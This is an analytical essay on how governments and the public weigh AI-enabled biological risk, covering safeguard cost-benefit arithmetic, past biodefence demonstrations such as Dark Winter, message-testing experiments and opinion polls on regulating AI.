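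An official who can't tell which forecasters are right can weight each view by how believable she finds it. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the true risk is 1% and a nineteen-in-twenty chance that there is no risk. Her overall estimate is then 0.05%, at which paying for safeguards would just break even. This is a strong argument for cheap safeguards, since she can think the worried experts are very probably wrong and still have reason to pay for them.

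Unfortunately, by the same arithmetic, the more the worried experts exaggerate, the less likely she has to think they are right. If they had claimed a risk of 10%, she would need to give them only one chance in 200 of being right. Describing a bigger disaster has the same effect, and if they described the end of humanity, almost any probability above zero would be enough. The table shows how much changing one assumption affects the answer.

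| Assumption | Yearly risk at which the safeguard breaks even |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
| The loss is $100 trillion | 0.0005% (1 in 200,000) |
| The safeguard removes 2% of the risk, not 20% | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| It also delays research worth $500 million a year | 0.3% (about 1 in 330) |

The original example leaves out the cost of research that the safeguard prevents, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in government spending. A safeguard that slows work on vaccines may even increase deaths from natural pandemics. If the lost research cost $500 million a year, that would be five times the cost of the safeguard itself and would raise the break-even point to the median forecast.

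Every input is a guess, including the share of the risk that a safeguard removes, which people question least. Attackers can look for a way around a safeguard, and safeguards also overlap. If five safeguards each stop 20% of the risk that gets past the others, the last one added removes only about 8% of the original risk (0.2 × 0.8⁴), and its break-even point is 0.12% instead of 0.05%. An official who assesses each proposal as if it were the only one will therefore approve too many.

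The calculation can still help someone decide whether to wait. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. The median forecast of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. An official who trusts the median would buy the $100 million safeguard whether the risk was 0.2%, 0.3% or 0.7%, so she gains nothing by waiting for the trial. Another official who thinks the risk is 0.005% would not buy it even if the trial doubled his estimate. The two disagree mostly about how many people would ever attempt an attack, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

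The trial could change the decision about the safeguard that also delays $500 million of research, because that safeguard breaks even at 0.3%, and the median, now 0.2%, might rise to 0.7% after the trial. Waiting makes more sense for expensive measures than for cheap ones, provided someone is running the trial.

### Two objections to precaution

The precautionary principle says, roughly, that people should guard against a serious harm before they have proof of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because every option carries risks. A government that restricts AI in biology might prevent an attack, but it might also delay a vaccine that would have stopped a natural pandemic. If the government must avoid any choice that could do serious harm, it can neither restrict AI nor leave it alone. Sunstein thinks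 the principle seems useful only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

His objection applies to anyone who assumes that caution has no downsides. As he acknowledges, it applies much less to weaker versions of the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, governments agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The philosopher Daniel Steel has also proposed a consistency test to address the paradox, under which a version of the principle can't justify a precaution that it would also forbid.

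The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that it makes sense to focus on avoiding the worst outcome when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they give up, and face an outcome they could not accept. The worst outcome must also be realistic, not merely imaginable. Sunstein himself accepts a limited principle of this kind for catastrophes.

A ban on AI in biology would fail Gardiner's test, because people care a great deal about new medicines. Checks on customers who order synthetic DNA come much closer to passing, since most honest customers would lose little more than some time and money. His requirement about probabilities is harder to judge, because forecasts that differ by a factor of 200 are hardly reliable but still give some information.

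In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) ask who should decide which risks are worth taking. Both worked at university centres that study catastrophic risk, and they argue that their field depends on a small and unrepresentative group. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from a few very rich people. By their count, one foundation had given $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by the end of 2021, and $196 million for work on risks from AI.

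Cremer and Kemp worry that the group's values can shape calculations that look neutral. Scholars who believe the future could hold trillions of happy people will assign an enormous value to the loss of that future, and may then accept extreme measures to prevent it, such as mass surveillance. Cremer and Kemp also noticed that researchers in the field were more willing to support halting dangerous biological research than halting AI. They suspect this is because AI is central to the future that many of these researchers hope for.

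One reply is that the case for modest safeguards does not depend on any of those beliefs. The $1 trillion in the example counts only harm to people alive now. Cremer and Kemp accept that people with very different values can agree that extinction would be bad, and the same is surely true of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their objection has more force against arguments that rely on the $100 trillion row of the table.

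While governments wait, the staff of a few AI companies, not the public, decide what to release and with what protections. Companies also help produce the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund Hong's trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design.

Cremer and Kemp want more of these decisions to go through democratic deliberation. The usual objection is that biological weapons are too technical and too secret for that, which is true of the methods. But ordinary citizens could discuss what yearly chance of an epidemic they would accept, and how long they would wait for a new medicine to lower that chance, without learning anything that would help an attacker.

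## Does making the danger concrete change minds?

Some campaigners and scientists doubt that a public discussion of biological risk would persuade anyone without any technical detail. For decades people have tried to make biological attacks easier to imagine, using a novel, a simulated crisis and, more than once, a test tube carried into a government building. Officials often acted afterwards, but it is much harder to show that they acted because of these efforts.

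### A president reads a thriller

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), a man releases an engineered virus in New York. President Bill Clinton read it soon after it came out. In *Germs* (2001), the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad recount that the novel alarmed him and he asked officials whether such an attack was plausible. On 10 April 1998 he met a small group of outside experts, including the Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Preston testified at a Senate hearing later that month.

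In May, Clinton announced that the government would stockpile medicines and vaccines against a biological attack, much as the experts had advised. In June he asked Congress for an extra $294 million for defence against biological and chemical terrorism. Congress provided an initial $51 million for the stockpile.

The novel had some influence, since Clinton raised it with his staff. But the government was already preparing for chemical and biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo had attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and in 1996 Congress had funded training for American cities. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to represent a quantity of anthrax, and within weeks he announced that all US troops would be vaccinated against the disease. The novel probably made Clinton more interested and may have sped up his decisions, but the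 government might well have created the stockpile without it.

Clinton did at least ask experts to check the story before he asked Congress for money. A novelist can invent a virus that does whatever the plot requires, so a president who acted on the book alone would have been preparing for a fictional threat.

### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, a dozen prominent Americans met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to play the National Security Council in a simulated smallpox attack. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies ran the exercise, called Dark Winter, with three other organisations, and about 50 other people watched. Sam Nunn, a former senator who had co-founded NTI that year, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

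The players learned that smallpox had appeared in three states and that the country had only 12 million doses of vaccine. They argued about who should get it and whether to close state borders, while actors and real journalists supplied the news. By the end, two weeks into the imagined crisis, 16,000 people had fallen ill in 25 states and 1,000 had died. In the worst case, the organisers projected three million cases and a million deaths.

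That projection depended heavily on the organisers' assumption that each patient would infect ten others, a figure they based on past European outbreaks. They started with 3,000 infections, and three further rounds at that rate give three million cases (3,000 × 10³). Later in 2001, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated in *Nature* that a patient in a modern population would infect between 3.5 and 6 others before anyone took countermeasures. At those rates, the same calculation gives between about 130,000 and 650,000 cases, which would still be a terrible epidemic but a much smaller one than the players had to respond to.

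Several participants described the exercise to Congress that July. Randall Larsen, a retired Air Force colonel who helped run it, has said that Vice President Dick Cheney watched a video of it on 20 September, nine days after the attacks on New York and Washington. When Cheney asked what a biological weapon looked like, Larsen took out a test tube of harmless powder he had carried past security.

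The government did buy far more smallpox vaccine, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the purchases to Dark Winter. Officials had ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. They ordered another 155 million in November 2001, after the anthrax letters. The exercise may explain why officials responded to an anthrax attack by buying smallpox vaccine, but intelligence agencies had worried about stolen smallpox samples for years, which could also explain it.

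Officials also struggled to make others share their alarm. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox. The vaccine can have serious side effects, and fewer than 40,000 workers accepted it.

### A box of test tubes

The best-known attempt to show officials how AI might add to the biological threat took place in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, entered the White House grounds to brief officials, carrying a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly. According to the report, an AI chatbot had given him the recipe.

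The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same box. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT for help and put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, which a colleague took to the meeting. Esvelt, who questioned the chatbot and judged its answers, was an expert who had spent years warning about this danger. Nobody in the room could tell from the test tubes how much of the work the chatbot had done.

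Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that chatbots greatly help people make biological weapons. If they do, the chance that an expert could prepare such a box might be 95%. If they add little, it might still be 80%, because the expert could rely on a search engine and his own knowledge. Seeing the box should raise the official's estimate only from 20% to 23%. The box is much better evidence that an expert can obtain the ingredients, which is a reason to check orders for synthetic DNA whether or not AI is involved.

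The demonstration would have been more informative if a person of similar skill had also tried to do the same with only a search engine. If that person had failed, officials would have had some reason to think the chatbot mattered.

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) says that the prop "sent a powerful message to security officials", but it does not quote any of them. Some months after the briefing, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed the government to reduce the misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA, according to a letter by Senator Jon Ossoff (2026). The timing is consistent with the test tubes having helped, but officials were hearing similar warnings from many people. The Center for New American Security's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) describes warnings from the heads of leading AI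 companies and from Vice President Kamala Harris, who said that AI-enabled bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". Nobody seems to have published what the officials at the briefing believed before and after it.

Casagrande was more cautious in writing. His statement for a Senate forum that December, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), described tests his company had run for AI developers. His team asked chatbots several dozen questions, at least ten times each, and the chatbots answered almost all of them accurately at least some of the time. Versions that imitated older models did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that a study a year later might find models that could truly help an attacker.

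He also told the senators that no sufficiently large study had measured how much chatbots could help. He described a small experiment by RAND and his company in which teams planned an attack on paper. Teams with a chatbot planned the operational side significantly better than teams with only the internet, but not the scientific side. The following month, RAND reported no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were overall. The improvement from older models to newer ones is a better reason for concern than the test tubes, and the lack of a large enough study is a reason for caution, but both are harder to show to an audience.

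### Chatbot transcripts in the newspaper

In April 2026, The New York Times published an investigation based on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists who test AI models had shared with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the newspaper that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. The newspaper disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright.

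Seven specialists read the transcripts for the newspaper, and those it quotes were divided. One called some of the chatbots' suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic", while another compared making a virus to taking apart and reassembling a Swiss watch, which no amateur could do. They had all read the same transcripts, so a concrete example did not settle their disagreement about what a reader could do with it.

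The investigation has become a useful story for campaigners. *How to solve AI biosecurity* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with Casagrande's black box and then turns to the Times. The investigation's influence on legislators is less clear. When Ossoff wrote to the White House science office about AI and synthetic DNA eight weeks later, he cited two scientific papers and an open letter from researchers and AI executives. He did not mention the newspaper, though he may have read it.

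The clearest effects came from demonstrations that the public never saw. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its chatbot, was so shaken by one answer that he went for a walk to clear his head. The company then added some safeguards, though he thought they were insufficient. Esvelt says that Anthropic changed its filters so that its chatbot would refuse to discuss one particular threat. In both cases, a specific finding reached people who could fix the fault themselves, whereas a senator who read the same transcript would have to start with a bill.

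### Which messages do people choose?

Anecdotes about briefings can't show how much a vivid example influenced officials, apart from everything else they heard. Experiments can isolate that effect better, but the experiments about AI have tested messages on ordinary people rather than officials.

Trippenbach and colleagues showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative.

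They used best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff. Each person saw four messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3.3 times per person (15 × 4 ÷ 18). A simple way to score a message is:

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Scores range from +1 for a message that always wins to −1 for one that always loses. Respondents can't call everything important with this method, which is useful because two-thirds of respondents will say they are concerned about almost any item on a list about this subject.

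Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Because every win for one message is a loss for others, the scores show only relative strength. A message could come top of the 18 even if it would persuade nobody to sign a petition, or last even if it would persuade everybody. The test therefore doesn't show that warnings about extinction have no effect, or that messages about jobs have a large one. Nobody signed anything during the test, and people are often wrong about what they would do. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give a reason for doubt, since participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action,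 and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

The researchers conclude that people respond to what feels concrete. But job loss and extinction differ in many other ways, and people may find layoffs more compelling because they think layoffs are more likely or expect to be affected by them. The messages about weapons were also not specifically about disease. To isolate the effect of concreteness, researchers would have to describe the same danger, with the same stated probability, to one group in general terms and to another in vivid detail, and then count how many people in each group acted.

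Vivid storytelling did poorly where it was tested. One message described an AI therapist that made a person doubt what was real, and it did badly enough to pull down the average for the whole mental health theme. The other two mental health messages averaged about zero. On jobs and children, plain statements of the risk worked better than emotional stories. A dramatic account is evidently neither necessary nor always sufficient to make a harm feel close to home.

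Seismic campaigns on AI, and in the paper the researchers argue for building a public movement around everyday harms, hoping this will also lead to rules against catastrophic ones. The results therefore support a strategy they already had in mind. That doesn't make the ranking wrong, and the researchers acknowledge several limits.

They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after a well-publicised warning in May 2023 and an international summit that November. Searches about AI and suicide jumped in August 2025, after news reports about a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Searches are weak evidence of opinion, but they are evidence of behaviour. They suggest that a real victim draws more attention than a statement by experts, and campaigners have no real victim of an AI-assisted pandemic to name.

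Fiction is the usual substitute, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success. About 100 million Americans watched it. President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", and four years later he signed a treaty to remove a whole class of nuclear missiles. But when William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast, they found almost no change in opinion on nuclear policy. As with *The Cobra Event*, the best evidence of the film's influence is its apparent effect on one powerful person.

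### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics object to vivid warnings because they expect talk of extinction to draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as spreading false information or discriminating against job applicants. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or described its benefits.

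Throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. Those who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe without becoming less concerned about present harms, at least over a few minutes.

This result is compatible with Seismic's, in which existential risk came last, because the two studies measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi found that a warning raises concern, while Seismic found that it is less effective than a message about jobs. A campaigner who can use only one slogan might reasonably follow Seismic's result, but a scientist deciding whether to mention catastrophe in an interview has little reason to avoid it.

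The Zurich experiments don't fully settle the critics' complaint. Legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, so catastrophic warnings could displace other subjects there even if they don't in readers' minds. The researchers also measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, not whether the concern would last or lead anyone to act.

### An evening at Harvard

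An hour of argument might change more minds than a headline. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both asking him to elaborate and raising counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward.

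About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median rose 20 points when the middle answer moved up just one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and six went down.

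People who said they had known little about the subject changed most. The table leaves out one person who had known nothing.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

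That pattern would matter for legislators, most of whom have heard only a little. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just heard several new arguments may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand.

The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less inclined to answer the second.

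The study also had no control group of similar people who answered both surveys without hearing the talk. Some attendees might have changed their answers anyway after an hour's thought, or given a higher figure because the question made it obvious what the speaker hoped for. The organisers could have partly addressed this by surveying a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it, so that nobody answered the same question twice. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The result still has some value, but only as evidence of how one sympathetic audience felt at the end of one evening, after a talk that was not about biology.

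### What vividness can cost

A prop can be just as persuasive when the claim behind it is false. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, held up a small vial at the UN Security Council while arguing that Iraq was hiding biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion, and Powell later called the speech a blot on his record. The vial, like Larsen's and Casagrande's test tubes, helped people picture a small amount of something deadly, but the dispute was over whether Iraq had such weapons.

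Publicity can also interest terrorists in biological weapons. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, obtained the computer that held the memo in Kabul in 2001. Al-Qaeda's biological programme achieved little, but American officials and commentators had apparently helped to inspire it while Cohen and Preston were trying to alert Washington to the danger.

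The scientists who spoke to The New York Times worried about this. Relman asked the newspaper to withhold the specifics of what he had seen, and Esvelt did not share some conversations at all. They spoke anyway because they hoped public scrutiny would make companies improve their products.

A vivid scenario can also make people prepare for the wrong attack. Hersman and Nelson open their article with the story of Casagrande's test tubes, but they agree with critics that focusing on a lone attacker with a virus hides other threats. If they are right, stories like that one add to the problem. Hersman and Nelson want separate safety tests for chemical weapons and explosives, because a model that can't help with a virus might still help with a bomb.

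Repeated warnings may also become less persuasive. The Times investigation appeared in April 2026, and within months the *Wall Street Journal* published another about chatbots and biological threats. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* summarises the *Journal*'s investigation. Biological agents account for only 0.02% of recorded terrorist attacks, according to a study cited by Fortune (2026), so most people who hear such warnings will see no attack follow.

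Research on weather warnings gives mixed evidence about how people respond to warnings after false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. However, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) interviewed people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes and found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether they evacuated. People there could watch a hurricane change course and understand why the forecast had been wrong, but they would have no similar way to see why a predicted AI-assisted attack did not happen.

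Warnings that give a date are the easiest to discredit. If someone predicts a large biological incident within a year and none occurs, sceptics will remember. A forecaster who puts the chance at 0.3% a year has nothing to retract after a year without one, but a figure like that is much harder to picture than a box of test tubes.

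## Does worry lead people to support early action?

A warning leads to early government action only if the people it alarms also want the government to deal with the danger, can agree on a measure, and care enough to affect how politicians behave. Researchers have studied these conditions for AI in general and for natural disasters, but hardly at all for AI-enabled biotechnology.

### From seeing a risk to wanting rules

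People who see AI as dangerous tend to want more regulation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3, with national averages from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. Agreement was stronger among people who saw AI as a high risk, and among those who knew more about AI, as measured by answering three factual questions correctly.

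People who want AI regulated may want it made safer, or they may want rules that help the industry grow. To separate these motives, Lundgren and Tallberg had people choose between pairs of imaginary proposals. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so they could isolate the effect of each. Aiming for safety rather than innovation raised the chance that people chose a proposal by about 12 percentage points, roughly four times the effect of either who made the proposal or where it applied.

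People who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. Chinese respondents supported regulation in general most strongly, but their preference for safety was small enough to be due to chance. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the results don't show what people would choose for AI in biology.

A worried person may still see no need for new rules if the existing ones seem good enough. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows link answers that help to predict each other once the other answers are known. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. It also depended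 on which parties people meant to vote for. Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of ideology, but they measured it by views on income equality and public ownership, which may explain the difference.

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In early 2026, 65% said so in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough, up from 69% a year earlier. But people may assume that somebody already checks who buys synthetic DNA, or that AI companies already have to test their models for biological dangers, and nobody seems to have asked them whether they do.

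These studies don't prove that worry causes support for rules, because the researchers randomly assigned the features of the proposals but not how worried people were. The influence could run the other way, since someone who already wants AI regulated has a reason to call it risky. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation two questions after asking about risk, so some people may have chosen an answer consistent with their earlier one. A third trait, such as a general wariness of anything new, could also produce both opinions. The researchers controlled for age, education, income, ideology and trust, but not for this wariness.

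The arrows in the German diagram may not show what causes what, because data collected at one moment often fit an arrow equally well in either direction. People may want laws because they think the planned ones are weak, or wanting strict laws may lead them to call the planned ones weak. Cremaschi and colleagues also ruled out some directions in advance.

To show that perceived danger increases support for early action, researchers would have to change how dangerous people think something is and then measure what policies they support. Lammers and colleagues did this for COVID-19 and found that correcting people's underestimates of its growth increased their support for social distancing. This suggests that the effect is real, but COVID-19 was already putting many people in hospital, so the result may not apply to threats that have yet to cause harm.

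### Pause, slow down or test first?

In Public First's September 2026 poll for Politico, 48% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know, The Blaze reported. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 15% of respondents (63 − 48) saw such a risk but did not favour a pause.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26% of the whole sample thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. But people who see at least a moderate risk and don't want a pause presumably take the risk somewhat seriously, so disbelief can't explain their position. They may doubt that a pause would work, or fear that China would ignore it, which is President Donald Trump's argument. Harris and Trump voters also differed slightly more over a pause than over the risk. Harris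 voters were 10 points more likely to see at least a moderate risk (70% to 60%) and 14 points more likely to want a pause (58% to 44%).

Caution about AI is popular, but milder or more conditional proposals get more support than more drastic ones. In a survey that Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute (2025) in autumn 2025, just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe, and nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. In a Fox News poll (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. CBS News (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

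Unlike most pollsters, who ask for an opinion on the spot, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation first gives people a briefing and the best arguments on each side, all reviewed by experts from both sides, and then asks what they would do. It surveyed 1,202 US adults this way between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The main proposal would require AI programs to pass a government test before being used for decisions about things like loans, jobs and medical coverage.

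The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes two arguments that come close to the dispute about biological risk. Of the respondents, 83% found it convincing that the government shouldn't wait for harm before it regulates something that could hurt millions of people, perhaps in ways nobody can yet foresee. But 60% found it convincing that the government should step in only when there is clear evidence of a problem, because caution costs money and delays benefits. At least 43% must therefore have found both arguments convincing. Many people evidently see the appeal of waiting, even if they would not choose it.

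After hearing opposing arguments that most respondents found persuasive, 79% still favoured the tests. This is better evidence of a considered view than a quick answer to a poll question would be. Support had also hardly changed since March 2024, when the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it at 81%.

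A third argument in the survey described a real case in which an AI program wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and some of them lost their homes. Overall, 84% found this argument convincing, almost the same share as for the argument about harm that nobody can foresee, but more people called it "very" convincing (47% compared with 39%). People seem willing to accept precaution in principle, but they are more certain when someone has already been harmed.

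The result may not carry over to AI-enabled biotechnology. Respondents had read about real harms. A test on a loan program also places little burden on the public, whereas a rule about biological models might delay a medicine that some respondents need.

### Longer lives or biological weapons

An older poll did ask people to weigh a medical benefit against a biological danger. *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* reports a poll of 1,114 US voters, conducted on 25 and 26 March 2024 for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for government oversight of AI. Respondents read about AI models that could each do one good thing and one bad thing, then chose whether developers should never build such a model, build it slowly under regulation, or build it freely.

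| The model could | but could also | Never build it | Build it slowly, with regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| do research that helps people live longer, healthier lives | do research to create more powerful biological weapons and viruses | 33% | 60% |
| protect computers from cyberattacks | launch cyberattacks | 34% | 58% |
| write elegantly | send scam emails | 51% | 42% |
| make riveting films | make fake videos that smear public figures | 53% | 40% |
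| make beautiful art | produce child sexual abuse images | 63% | 32% |

Nearly twice as many people would forbid the art model as the biology model, although a biological weapon could kill millions. This may be because people react most strongly to harms they can picture. They know that child sexual abuse images exist and harm real children, but nobody has seen an AI-made virus kill anyone.

Responses to the cyberattack question count against familiarity with the harm as the main explanation. Cyberattacks were widely known by 2024 and had closed hospitals and pipelines, yet only 34% of respondents would have forbidden a model that could launch them. If familiarity were the main reason, this figure should have been closer to the 51% for scam emails.

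Differences in the benefits fit the results better. Only a third chose "never" for the two models that offered health or security. More people did so for the other three, which offered art, writing or films, things people already make without AI. A voter gives up very little by forbidding the art model but may give up years of life by forbidding the medical one. The health and security models could also help defend against the harm they might cause, because medical research produces vaccines and a security program can stop an attack.

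Harm probably matters too. The three creative models offered roughly similar pleasures, but the share who chose "never" was 10 percentage points higher for abuse images than for fake videos. Many people consider those images so wrong that no benefit could justify them.

The poll can't separate these explanations, because the benefit and the harm changed together. Pollsters could separate them by also asking about a model that makes art but could create biological weapons, and one that extends lives but could produce abuse images. If benefits drive the answers, far more people would forbid the art model than the life-extending one.

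The 33% is still striking, because those voters would give up longer and healthier lives to avoid the danger. Another 60% wanted regulation, so hardly anyone thought the danger could be ignored. However, the question gave no probability that anyone would misuse the model, and a respondent who assumed a one-in-two chance would reasonably answer differently from one who assumed one in a thousand.

### What voters reward

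Politicians who act early usually have to spend money now, so they need some reason to expect a reward. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra examined whether voters provide one. They combined results from more than 3,000 counties in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county. They then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending, after accounting for disaster damage.

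Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but they detected no similar gain from spending on preparation. In the period they studied, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million on preparation, which is roughly what one would expect if politicians were responding to what voters reward.

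Healy and Malhotra also compared spending on preparation with the damage in later years, and estimated that each dollar saved about $15. If that is right, a president who moved $100 million from relief to preparation would prevent about $1.5 billion of damage but could expect to lose votes. The estimate is on the high side. In 2019 the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that federal grants for protection against floods, storms, earthquakes and fires saved $6 per dollar, which would still make preparation an excellent investment.

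Voters may have had sensible reasons for not rewarding spending on preparation, even though the paper's title calls them myopic. Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) used a mathematical model to show that even rational voters might refuse to reward prevention. A family that receives a relief cheque knows the money was useful, but few people can tell whether a new flood wall was necessary or a favour to a builder. The sums spent on preparation were also so small that many voters probably never heard of them.

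Some evidence suggests that voters also reward governments for responding to a pandemic. Damien Bol and colleagues compared Western Europeans who happened to answer a survey just before their governments imposed lockdowns in March 2020 with people who answered just after. Those who answered after were more likely to support the party in power. By then the disease was in the news every day, so the result shows only that voters may reward a government for acting once a danger is obvious.

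The comparison with AI is limited because Healy and Malhotra studied spending, whereas a law that makes companies test their models or screen DNA orders costs the government very little. Voters may also judge a new law differently from a grant. But a politician who prevents an AI-assisted pandemic would have even less to show for it than one who pays for a flood wall, which people can at least see. This fits with what officials told Nathan and Hyams about short-term incentives.

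### Who decides when few voters are watching

Few people vote on the basis of AI, even among those who fear it most. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% of respondents thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

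That leaves only about 2% of the sample who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. They are roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). The percentages are rounded, but people who think AI will probably end humanity seem almost no more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. "Don't care" is too harsh, since people could name only two issues and may care a great deal about a third.

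Voters who do care about AI also can't easily show it in how they vote. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either major party was better at handling AI. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but a candidate who ignores this concern risks little if the other candidate has no clearer plan.

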